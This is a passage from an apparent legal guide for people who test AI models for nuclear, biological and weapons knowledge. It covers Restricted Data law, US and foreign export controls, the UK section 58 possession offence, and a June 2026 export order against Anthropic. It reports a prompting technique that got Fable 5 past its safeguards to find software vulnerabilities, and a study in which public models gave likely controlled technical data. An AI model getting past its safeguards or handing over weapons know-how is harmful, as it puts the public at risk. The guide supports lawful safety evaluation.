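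Warren thought *The Progressive*'s case differed from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers were historical, and the government had shown little danger from publishing them beyond embarrassment. *The Progressive*'s article was about the hydrogen bomb, and Congress had passed a statute that specifically covered such information. He compared publishing it to revealing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 the government could prevent. He based his decision mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk", because a court could later correct a mistaken restriction on the press but a nuclear war would be irreversible.

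One objection to that reasoning is that if the possible harm is large enough, even a very small chance of it will outweigh any loss of speech, and the government will win every case about nuclear weapons. Warren did require more than a bare possibility, finding that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable. But the danger he described is hard to call immediate, because it was that a country might develop a bomb somewhat faster, years later, and only if it had an industrial base that few countries had.

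Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the same test to proposals to classify AI research. They expect courts to treat such a scheme as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional unless the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also think the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a language model, but probably not the model's weights. If they are right, a researcher who tests a model for nuclear weapons knowledge has a stronger constitutional argument for publishing a report on the test than for releasing the model.

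The argument is most useful against an order blocking publication. It is less certain to help someone the government prosecutes after publication, since the *Progressive* case never reached that stage. A tester who has not yet shared anything would do better to leave out the sensitive details than to rely on an untested defense.

### Whether a model's outputs or weights can be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* gives the fullest argument for applying the Act to language models. They argue from *The Progressive* that if Morland could create Restricted Data by combining public facts, a model that does the same may create it too, and a developer whose model gives that data to a user may be communicating it. They think there is "a high chance" of liability even if everything in the model's answer came from public sources.

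Zhang and Henderson's argument about weights depends on whether the developer can control the model's output. The developer of a hosted model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers are secret. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and remove the safeguards. If those weights contain nuclear information that users can retrieve, Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights, or the part of them responsible for the information, might be secret from the moment of training.

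The Act's wording gives this some support. Section 2274 covers any document, plan, model or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data", though in 1954 "model" meant a physical model. The department's rule defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Weights that do not contain a readable weapon design might still reveal one when someone runs them. This language is broader than section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act, which probably does not cover ordinary weights.

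Even so, a model can answer many nuclear physics questions without anyone being able to retrieve a secret from it. The argument is much stronger for a model trained on classified documents or a collection of detailed weapons material than for one trained on ordinary public text. No court appears to have applied the Act to a model's outputs or weights.

Intent is the harder part of the argument. Zhang and Henderson say that Warren took "reason to believe" almost for granted once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. They add that developers have made the government's task easier by warning publicly that their models may soon pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so a company's safety report could become evidence against it.

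They are right that Warren gave little attention to the editors' state of mind, but they give too little weight to the official warnings that came first. A general statement that future models may be dangerous is also quite different from knowing that a particular answer contains a secret and that a recipient will misuse it. Their summary of the offences is too broad where it applies "reason to believe" to people who receive or tamper with the data, because sections 2275 and 2276 require the prosecutor to prove actual intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

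Their estimate of a high chance of liability therefore seems too high for a controlled test. A model cannot commit the offence because it is not a legal person. When an employee questions the company's own model and reads the answer in the office, it is unclear whether anyone has communicated anything to another person. The risk increases when a developer lets outside testers use a model without safeguards. It is greatest when the developer releases the weights after a test has shown that they produce accurate, detailed weapon designs, because the company's own results then give it reason to believe that some user will misuse the weights.

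In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) rated it "somewhat unlikely" that the government would use the Act to license the creation or release of AI models without new legislation. That estimate is more than two years old and concerns a licensing system, so it gives little reassurance to a company with one alarming transcript.

### Countries that restrict possession or disclosure

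Canada and Australia control possession itself, so a tester there cannot rely on keeping the file private. Under section 26 of Canada's Nuclear Safety and Control Act, a person needs a licence to "possess, transfer, import, export, use or abandon" prescribed information, subject to exceptions in the regulations. Prescribed information includes information about the design, production and use of nuclear weapons, and any record of it. The regulations exclude information that has become public in accordance with the Act, but a model's answer does not qualify just because the model was trained on text from the internet.

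The Act also makes it an offence to possess, without authorisation, prescribed information that someone could use to produce a nuclear weapon. The maximum sentence is ten years. Before running detailed weapon-design questions, a Canadian tester should therefore ask the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which administers the Act, whether an exception applies.

Australia's Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987 requires a permit to possess "associated technology", which includes documents with information that applies primarily to nuclear weapons or to certain sensitive processes, such as enrichment and reprocessing. The term excludes information that is lawfully available to the public, which protects a test built from published questions. If a model's answer combines published facts into a design that nobody has published, the exclusion may not cover a document containing that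 answer. The Act also controls communicating the information in such a document.

The UK's specific nuclear offences cover disclosure. Section 79 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to disclose information that "might prejudice the security" of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends to prejudice that security or is reckless about it. A test about guarding, transport or sabotage can therefore create a legal risk in the UK even if it has no questions about weapon design. Section 80 allows ministers to prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment, which they did by regulation in 2004. Both offences carry up to seven years in prison, and a prosecution in England and Wales needs the Attorney General's consent.

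These differences affect where a team should keep its files. An American company that stores a transcript in Virginia does not commit an offence under the Atomic Energy Act merely by possessing it, but an employee in Toronto who downloads the same transcript may need a licence. The exceptions in Canada and Australia are partly in regulations, which governments can amend more easily than the Acts, so the reviewer should check both and record the date of the check.

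### How developers test without holding the secrets

Developers have dealt with the problem in two main ways: asking the government to do the sensitive testing, or using only unclassified questions.

Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to test whether its AI will share sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA specialists had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The specialists could use classified knowledge to ask questions and judge the answers without giving that knowledge to the company.

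Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025, explained that the NNSA gives the company only high-level measures and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic does not publish the results. These limits greatly reduce the legal risk, but outside researchers cannot check how the model performed.

The two organisations also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share, and Anthropic used the list to develop and test the classifier on artificial conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported about 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. The classifier caught roughly 95 percent of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. With real users, however, it flagged some harmless conversations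 when nuclear issues were in the news. The accuracy figure measures how well the classifier recognises dangerous conversations, not how much Claude knows about building a weapon.

OpenAI tested Deep Research, a web-research tool released in February 2025, on multiple-choice questions about nuclear and radiological knowledge. In the tool's system card, the company said that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to judge whether specific steps in making a weapon were accurate. It said a fuller evaluation would require work with the Energy Department.

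Smaller developers and independent researchers usually have no such partner, so unclassified multiple-choice questions are often their only practical option. A high score shows that a model understands the published science but doesn't show whether it could design a working weapon. If the model produces a detailed design unprompted, the team has nobody who can lawfully tell them whether it is correct. That uncertainty helps the team legally, because testers who cannot tell a real design from a plausible mistake have less reason to believe that anyone could use the output to cause harm.

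## Checking export controls on technical information

The Atomic Energy Act protects nuclear secrets, while export controls cover a much wider range of weapons information, most of which isn't secret. An American company can lawfully hold this information and discuss it among Americans, but may need a licence to show it to a foreigner. The nationality column is therefore the most important part of the record at this stage of the review.

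Two sets of US rules matter most. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civil and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Someone reviewing a test of nuclear knowledge should also check the Energy Department's Part 810 rules. These cover unclassified nuclear technology, such as enrichment and reprocessing.

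### What counts as technology or technical data

Under the EAR, "technology" is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Many entries on the control list cover only information "required" for a listed item, meaning information peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list. Know-how that matters only for a listed pathogen probably meets that test, but a laboratory technique that works equally well on baker's yeast probably does not. Bloomfield and colleagues cite proprietary information on producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin as examples of what the EAR controls.

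ITAR controls "technical data", which is information required to design, develop, produce or operate anything on the US Munitions List. In biology, that list covers agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes. Information about growing a natural pathogen therefore usually falls under the EAR, while information about turning it into a better weapon may fall under ITAR. A long conversation with a model can move from one regime to the other without anybody noticing. If the company can't tell which applies, it can ask the State Department for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

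Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that both regimes can therefore cover text written by a model, as they would the same text in an engineer's email. The wording of the definitions supports that conclusion, but neither agency has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

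### How an export happens inside one office

Sharing a file in a US office can be a deemed export only if the recipient is a foreign person, which broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected refugee. An engineer who moves from a work visa to a green card therefore stops being a foreign person, even though their nationality has not changed.

The regimes differ on which country counts as receiving the export. Under the EAR it is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under ITAR it is every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Suppose a biologist was born in Iran, gave up Iranian citizenship and is now a Canadian working in Boston. Releasing EAR-controlled information to this biologist is an export to Canada, but releasing ITAR-controlled information is also an export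 to Iran, for which the State Department would normally refuse a licence.

A release must actually reveal the information. In a 2016 rule quoted by Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said that "potential access" is not a release and that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily one. A Canadian grader who has permission to open a results folder but never does has probably received nothing under the EAR. The company will want access logs to show that the grader never opened it. Information can also be released in conversation, so reading a transcript aloud in a meeting can be an export.

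Under both regimes, sending or storing unclassified information in another country is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, the encryption meets set standards, and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including China and Russia. Many ordinary cloud services do not qualify because the provider can decrypt the files.

### Why ITAR leaves fewer routes

A company that wants to share controlled information with a foreign colleague has several options under the EAR. It needs no licence to send certain biological technologies to members of the Australia Group, a 43-member association that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, this may be enough for a developer whose foreign staff come mainly from those countries. For others, an exception called GOV may cover releases to a foreign government agency working with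 the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence. The agency must use the information for official rather than commercial purposes, so the exception might suit a government testing institute but not a contractor.

The ITAR options are much narrower. Nearly every export of technical data needs State Department authorisation, even to close allies. ITAR has exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia, but they exclude controlled information about biological agents. In practice, testers can either get authorisation or keep the information among US persons, but the second option may exclude the best experts from the test.

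| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Know-how for items with civil and military uses | Know-how for items on the US Munitions List |
| Country a deemed export goes to | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship ever held, and any current permanent residency |
| Biological information to close allies | Often no licence needed | Authorisation needed |
| Public websites | Count as publication if open to all without restriction | Not among the listed channels |
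| Unrestricted research meant for publication | Excluded, wherever the researcher works | Excluded at accredited US colleges and universities |

### A prompt, an output and a report

Suppose an American tester in Boston works for a developer alongside a South African toxicologist on a work visa. South Africa is not in the Australia Group, so the easier EAR route is probably unavailable. The two exchange a prompt, the model's output and a final report.

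A prompt often contains little that export controls could cover, since a question about how to make something doesn't explain how to make it. But if the American adds a partial protocol, a hint from an expert or a confidential document, showing the prompt to the toxicologist may be an export. If the toxicologist writes the prompt alone and gives it to the American, nothing has passed to a foreign person yet. Bloomfield and colleagues include a similar case, a Canadian who designs prompts about ricin, among interactions that may be exports. The risk there seems to lie mainly in the model's reply and in any controlled material the company gives the Canadian to work from.

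The output matters more. If the American runs the prompt and reads the answer, no export occurs until the toxicologist opens the transcript, however dangerous the answer is. If the toxicologist runs the prompt, the answer reaches a foreign person before anyone has checked it, and the company may have made an unlicensed export by providing the model. An expert usually needs hours to decide whether technical text is controlled, as Just Security notes, so the company can't check each reply as it appears.

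A report that gives only scores and general conclusions should be safe to share, but one that quotes the model's best answers, corrects its mistakes or explains which technical step it solved may contain controlled information. The engineers who later improve the model's safeguards may also need examples of the answers it should refuse. Many of them may be foreign nationals, so sharing those examples with them can count as another export.

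When an outside tester in London uses an American company's hosted model, Just Security argues that the developer is the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards apply, while the user only receives the answer. That is a sensible reading of the EAR, which defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the power to control the sending. But if the tester forwards the answer to a colleague in Johannesburg, that may be a re-export, for which the US rules can hold the tester responsible.

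### When public facts stop being public information

Both regimes exclude information that is already public, but the exclusions are narrower than testers often assume and do not cover everything a model learned from the internet. The EAR excludes "published" information, which must be available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". ITAR excludes information in the "public domain", but only if it became public through listed channels, such as bookshops, libraries and patents. Information on a web page may therefore qualify for the EAR exclusion but not the ITAR one.

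The exclusions apply to the information a person shares, not to the material a model trained on. Confidential test results and know-how that appears in no published source can therefore be controlled, but a passage that repeats a published paper should keep the paper's published status. Just Security adds that an answer isn't published merely because anyone can use the model, since the developer has sent that answer to only one user.

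The exclusion is less certain to apply when every fact in an answer is public but the arrangement is new. The Energy Department's rule on nuclear secrets expressly addresses compilations, but neither export regime appears to. An answer that puts three published methods in a sensible order has a fair claim to the exclusion, but one that explains how to overcome a problem the published papers leave unsolved does not. Testers are in a much stronger position if they can name a public source for every technical statement, and for the links between statements, than if they can say only that the training data was public.

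Universities have another exclusion, for "fundamental research" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. They can lose it by accepting restrictions on publication. Responsible researchers who test models for weapons knowledge will often agree to keep the worst outputs confidential, and the exclusion may not cover those outputs. ITAR also limits the exclusion to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, which is a problem for independent non-profits.

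### Evidence that public models produce controlled information

Staff at the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions covering several categories of the Munitions List. They hired no hackers and used no jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). An expert who had previously analysed commodity jurisdiction questions for the State Department helped assess the answers. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would likely qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

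This is good evidence that the risk is real. It doesn't show how often models produce controlled information, because the institute set out only to prove that they can. The institute also withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide, so outsiders don't know whether they included chemical or biological weapons.

Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they worked, which matters legally as well as scientifically. Wrong information is hard to describe as "required" to produce a weapon, so an answer that looks like technical data to an expert might fall outside the definition if it would fail in practice. But a tester who relied on that argument would be depending on the model's answer being wrong.

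### The limits on helping weapons work

Unlike the rules above, which control the movement of information, section 744.6 of the EAR controls what "US persons" do, even if they export nothing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the President to regulate such activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented that requirement in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), an amendment covering support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. The official online text of the section, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, was current to 13 August 2026.

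For this section, a US person includes anyone physically in the United States, as well as citizens and permanent residents anywhere. The South African toxicologist in Boston therefore counts as a US person when helping with the test, despite being a foreign person when receiving a transcript. "Support" includes performing any service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" weapons work. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a person can't avoid having knowledge by refusing to look.

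Read broadly, those words could cover a tester who persuades a model to design part of a biological weapon. But the structure of the rule supports the view of Bloomfield and colleagues that good-faith testing is not weapons development and does not assist it. The rule prohibits support for the design, development or production of weapons. In an ordinary test nobody is doing that work, so there is nothing to support unless the tester knows that the answer may reach someone who is.

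The word "design" creates a difficulty because a prosecutor could argue that the model's answer is a design and that the tester knowingly helped produce it. This reading would also make criminals of biodefence researchers who sketch a threat in order to counter it, which is a good reason to doubt that a court would accept it. The risk is more serious when a tester does more than ask questions, for example by correcting a design until it would work and then sending it to unvetted people.

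Bloomfield and colleagues asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to confirm that genuine biosecurity testing needs no licence under section 744.6. As of 5 December 2026, BIS appears to have issued no such guidance. BIS can notify a person that a particular activity needs a licence, but an older copy of the section posted by BIS states that the absence of a notice "does not excuse" anyone from complying.

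### Penalties and waiting times

Both regimes have maximum criminal penalties of 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of $1 million per violation. The civil maximum, adjusted for inflation in January 2025, is about $374,000 per violation under the EAR and about $1.27 million under ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. The agencies can also take away a company's right to export.

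An honest tester is more likely to face civil penalties than criminal charges, because only wilful violations are crimes. If each release counts separately, sharing one folder of 40 controlled transcripts with a foreign colleague could count as many violations. Both agencies generally reduce penalties for companies that promptly report their own violations.

An application for a first authorisation can take a month or more. A single round of testing may need several applications, because the foreign colleagues come from different countries and each agency controls some of the information. An executive order gives the government up to 90 days to resolve a Commerce application or send it to the President, and a difficult application can take much of that time.

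Licensing alone can't prevent every accidental release, because an American developer's foreign staff may be using a new model every day before anyone has tested it. Just Security recommends a technology control plan, a set of internal rules that universities and defence companies already use. The plan would involve logging the use of internal models, screening staff, restricting digital and physical access, training employees and auditing compliance. It can reduce the risk without excluding foreign researchers, but its logs are themselves test materials, so somebody has to control who reads them.

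### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The controls described above apply to information transferred during a test. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also treated access to a model as requiring an export licence.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The dispute was about cyberattacks, but the legal method could also apply to CBRN weapons.

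On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

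Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including one of its smallest, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison would matter to anyone asking why the government restricted only these two models.

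Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

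### The legal objections to the order

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and privately. BIS had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the letter's breadth as unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

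Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. The second provision does not seem to support a ban on access by a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. The first has no such limit by country, but four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

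A more basic objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the agency did not already have that power.

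The government could argue that access to a model might eventually transfer the technology, because someone can send the model millions of questions and train a copy on the replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because the EAR's deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The analogy is persuasive but inexact, since copying a model through its answers may be easier than reconstructing a program's source code.

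Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead base its case on the model's answers, some of which might themselves be controlled technology. This avoids the problem about access, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it supports controls only on particular dangerous answers, unless the safeguards are so weak that nothing less than a ban on all use by foreigners would work. The letter named the models and did not mention any category of answer.

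Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint. As of 5 December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled. Since the government has withdrawn the restriction, a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

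Later rulemaking has not settled the point either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, requires licences for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS attached that control to the chips, which suggests it is somewhat cautious about calling remote use itself an export. The rule also formally rescinds an unenforced Biden-era regulation that had put certain model weights on the control list, but it gives testers no exemption.

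### What the order changes for testers

The order gives testers a reason to prepare for a sudden loss of access. Foreign graders, a developer's own foreign safety researchers and a partner institute abroad could all have to stop work at once. Rozenshtein points out that some of them may be the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government. A team can reduce the disruption by recording nationalities before a test starts and naming US persons who could take over each role.

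The Anthropic order also shows that a test result can trigger a restriction. Officials acted after learning of a bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. A developer that discovers its model can help with a biological weapon should expect a similar response, perhaps through informal pressure rather than a letter. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick relaxed the order.

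No general rule requires foreign testers to have a licence to use an American model, and the June letter bound only Anthropic. The better-established risk is still that a foreign person will receive a particular answer containing controlled information, and withdrawing the letter did not remove that risk.

### Sending know-how abroad from the UK, EU and Australia

Other countries also control technical information sent by email or made available online. Most of their control lists come from the same international agreements as the American lists, so a file controlled in the United States will usually be controlled in the United Kingdom too. Their rules differ from the American ones mainly in how they treat sharing information with a foreign colleague inside the country.

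Great Britain's export control rules are in the Export Control Order 2008 and a dual-use regulation retained from EU law. A tester exports controlled technology by emailing it abroad, letting someone abroad open it on a shared drive, or describing it in enough detail to someone abroad over the telephone. Handing a file containing that technology to a South Korean colleague in London is not normally an export. A transfer within the UK may still need a licence if the sender knows that someone intends to use the technology abroad for weapons of mass destruction, though an honest tester should have no such knowledge.

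The EU's Regulation 2021/821 defines electronic export in much the same way. Sending technical information from Paris to Munich is not an export under the regulation, although a short list of the most sensitive items needs permission even between member states. A general authorisation covers many exports to close partners such as the United States and the UK, but it excludes some sensitive items, so a reviewer has to check the entry for the technology. The regulation also has a limited counterpart to the deemed export. Someone in Paris who gives technical assistance to a visitor living outside the EU may need permission if the authorities have warned that the assistance could contribute to a CBRN weapon.

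Australia has moved closest to the American model. Since amendments to its Defence Trade Controls Act took full effect in March 2025, it has been an offence to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. There are exceptions for fundamental research and for citizens and permanent residents of listed countries, most of them allies. The maximum sentence is ten years. A separate Australian law prohibits services that a person believes or suspects may assist a weapons-of-mass-destruction programme, much as section 744.6 does in the United States.

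| Place | Emailing controlled know-how abroad | Showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export | Export to the colleague's country |
| Great Britain | Export | Normally free, unless the sender knows of a weapons use abroad |
| European Union | Export if it leaves the EU | Normally free, with a limited rule for visitors |
| Australia | Supply that needs a permit | Needs a permit unless an exception applies |

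All three exclude technology in the public domain, which generally means technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, so the doubt about new combinations of public facts arises under them too. Because US rules still apply to American know-how abroad, someone in London who lawfully receives a controlled file from Boston may need both a British and an American licence to send it on to Johannesburg.

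## Checking terrorism offences of possessing instructions

Terrorism law can apply to a file that never leaves the tester's laptop, whereas a tester can usually satisfy export controls by keeping the file inside the country and away from foreign nationals. In the UK, having bomb-making instructions is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse, and the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone planned an attack. Comparable laws elsewhere usually require a terrorist purpose or connection, which an honest tester lacks, so the review focuses mainly on the British offence.

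### What section 58 forbids

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* covers information of a kind "likely to be useful" to someone carrying out or preparing a terrorist act. A person commits the offence by collecting or recording such information, possessing a document or record that contains it, or viewing or otherwise accessing such a document over the internet. Electronic records count. Parliament added the viewing offence in April 2019 and made clear that collecting includes downloading. One viewing is enough, because Parliament dropped the condition in the government's first draft that required three.

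The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or six months if a magistrates' court deals with the case. These details come from the text as amended to 22 May 2024, so a reviewer should check for later changes before relying on them.

A related offence, section 57, covers possessing an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. Section 58 has no such requirement, and prosecutors use it against people who are not terrorists. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children in Southport in 2024. He was also convicted under section 58 of possessing an al-Qaeda training manual, although the authorities did not classify the attack as terrorism. Jonathan Hall, a barrister, wrote the report as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reports to Parliament each year on how these laws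 work.

### Which information counts

The courts have narrowed section 58, which would cover a street map if read literally. In *K v Regina* (February 2008), the Court of Appeal held that a document must be of a kind likely to give a terrorist practical assistance. The section does not cover propaganda that only encourages attacks.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the offence in March 2009 in two cases it heard together. According to the case note *Regina v G; Regina v J*, G had collected information and drawn up plans in prison for bombing a local army centre, and J had digital materials on terrorist training. The Lords said the information must, by its nature, be designed to provide practical assistance to a terrorist, but it need not be useful only to terrorists. Information on where to get explosives can qualify even though a bank robber would also want it.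 The following year, in *R v AY*, the Court of Appeal contrasted such material with information "of general use to any person".

This helps a tester sort questions in advance. An answer explaining how viruses infect cells is of general use to students and doctors, unlike one that sets out how to build and use an explosive device against a crowd. The hard cases are answers that solve a laboratory problem relevant to both a weapon and ordinary research. A long transcript can start as general science and become a section 58 document by the end. Some nuclear answers may give a terrorist no practical help, because only a state with a large industry could use the information.

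The test concerns the document itself, so a prosecutor cannot make an innocent document criminal by proving what its owner meant to do with it. But *K* allows outside evidence to explain what a document means, as an expert might explain a code. If a tester has both the questions and the answer sheet from a multiple-choice test, a court can read them together.

If the model's answer is wrong, a tester could argue that instructions that would fail are not likely to be useful to anyone. That argument has some merit but is risky, because section 58 refers to information "of a kind" likely to be useful, and a mostly correct recipe with one error may still be of that kind. The tester would also need an expert to say the answer was wrong.

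### What makes an excuse reasonable

In the 2009 cases, the House of Lords rejected an easy defence that testers would have had for about a year. The court in *K* had also said that any purpose other than assisting terrorism, even a criminal one, was a reasonable excuse. Mental Health Law Online reports that the Lords thought this left the word "reasonable" with no substance. If someone wants the information for a bank robbery, that explains why they have it but isn't a reasonable excuse.

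G, who had paranoid schizophrenia, had said that he made his plans to "wind up" prison officers who were provoking him. The Lords held that neither his illness nor this motive could make his conduct objectively reasonable. Other defendants have failed with political or medical explanations. LCCSA's *R v F (2007)* (2007) summarises a ruling that trying to overthrow an undemocratic foreign government is not a reasonable excuse. In *R v Dunleavy* (2021), the defendant relied partly on an autism diagnosis, and the Court of Appeal upheld the judge's decision not to let the jury consider the defence. CaseMine's *Limitation of Reasonable Excuse Defence in Terrorism Offences* notes that Dunleavy intended to share the documents on extremist forums. Dinesson's *(Un)reasonable excuses* (2022) criticises the present form of section 58 and argues for reform, paying particular attention to autistic defendants.

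None of these people resembles a safety tester. *R v AY* is more useful because the judges discussed people with good reasons for having such information, such as a genuine research student writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare and a bomb disposal expert who studies improvised devices to teach others how to neutralise them. Both could put their purpose before a jury. The court rejected the prosecution's arguments that a defendant's purpose was irrelevant and that only officially authorised people could plan to use such information in the field.

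The bomb disposal expert is the closest analogy for someone testing an AI model, since both study dangerous instructions to prevent harm. A prosecutor could point out that the expert studies devices that terrorists already build, while the tester may cause a model to write instructions that did not exist before. The tester can reply that the model could write them for anyone, and that the developer cannot block dangerous outputs that nobody has found. A jury should find that persuasive if the developer will see the results and act on them. It is less persuasive for a hobbyist who collects alarming answers and tells nobody.

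*R v AY* also suggests how prosecutors might challenge a tester's excuse. They can show that the explanation is false, without having to prove the real purpose, or they can accept it and persuade the jury that it was still unreasonable to have the material. The more dangerous the information, the harder it is to justify having it. A tester may therefore need to explain why a less sensitive question would not have served the same research purpose, and why so many people needed copies.

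The date of possession also matters. Prosecutors in *R v AY* charged the defendant with possessing the files on the day of his arrest, and he said he had given up his original plan by then. The court said the jury would have to consider whether he still had a reasonable excuse on that date. So a tester who had a good reason to save an answer in March may no longer have a reasonable excuse for possessing it in December if the team finished grading in April.

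**The burden of proof favours the defendant more than the wording of section 58 suggests.** The section requires a defendant "to prove" a reasonable excuse, but under section 118 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecutor must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. Under *R v AY*, the judge must also leave the excuse to the jury unless no jury could find it reasonable. A test plan written before the first prompt would be good evidence of an excuse, and much stronger than a purpose that the tester first describes in a police interview.

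### The wording on research and journalism

When Parliament widened the offence in 2019, it also listed some reasonable excuses. A person has a reasonable excuse if they acted or possessed the material "for the purposes of" academic research or work as a journalist. They also have one if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained or was likely to contain such information.

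The first part gives university testers strong protection. The section treats academic research as a reasonable excuse and does not separately require the research to be sensible or well designed. A prosecutor would therefore mainly have to disprove that research was the purpose. Poor design could still be evidence that the research was not genuine.

The Act doesn't define "academic research". It applies the term to the purpose of a person's conduct and doesn't mention their employer, so the term could cover a company scientist who designs a proper study and intends to publish it. A routine check before a product launch fits the term less well. The list is not exhaustive, however, so a company tester can rely on the general defence and argue that preventing misuse of the company's own product is an objectively good reason. That argument seems strong, but no court appears to have considered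 it.

The excuse of not knowing may be available to a server engineer, but not to the person who wrote the prompts. The UK's testing defence for AI-generated sexual images does not apply to section 58.

### The Nottingham arrests

The closest case of research raising a section 58 question happened at the University of Nottingham in May 2008. Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student in politics, downloaded a 1,500-page version of an al-Qaeda training manual while preparing a doctoral proposal on radical Islamic groups. He sent it to Hicham Yezza, a clerical worker at the university, because Yezza had access to a printer.

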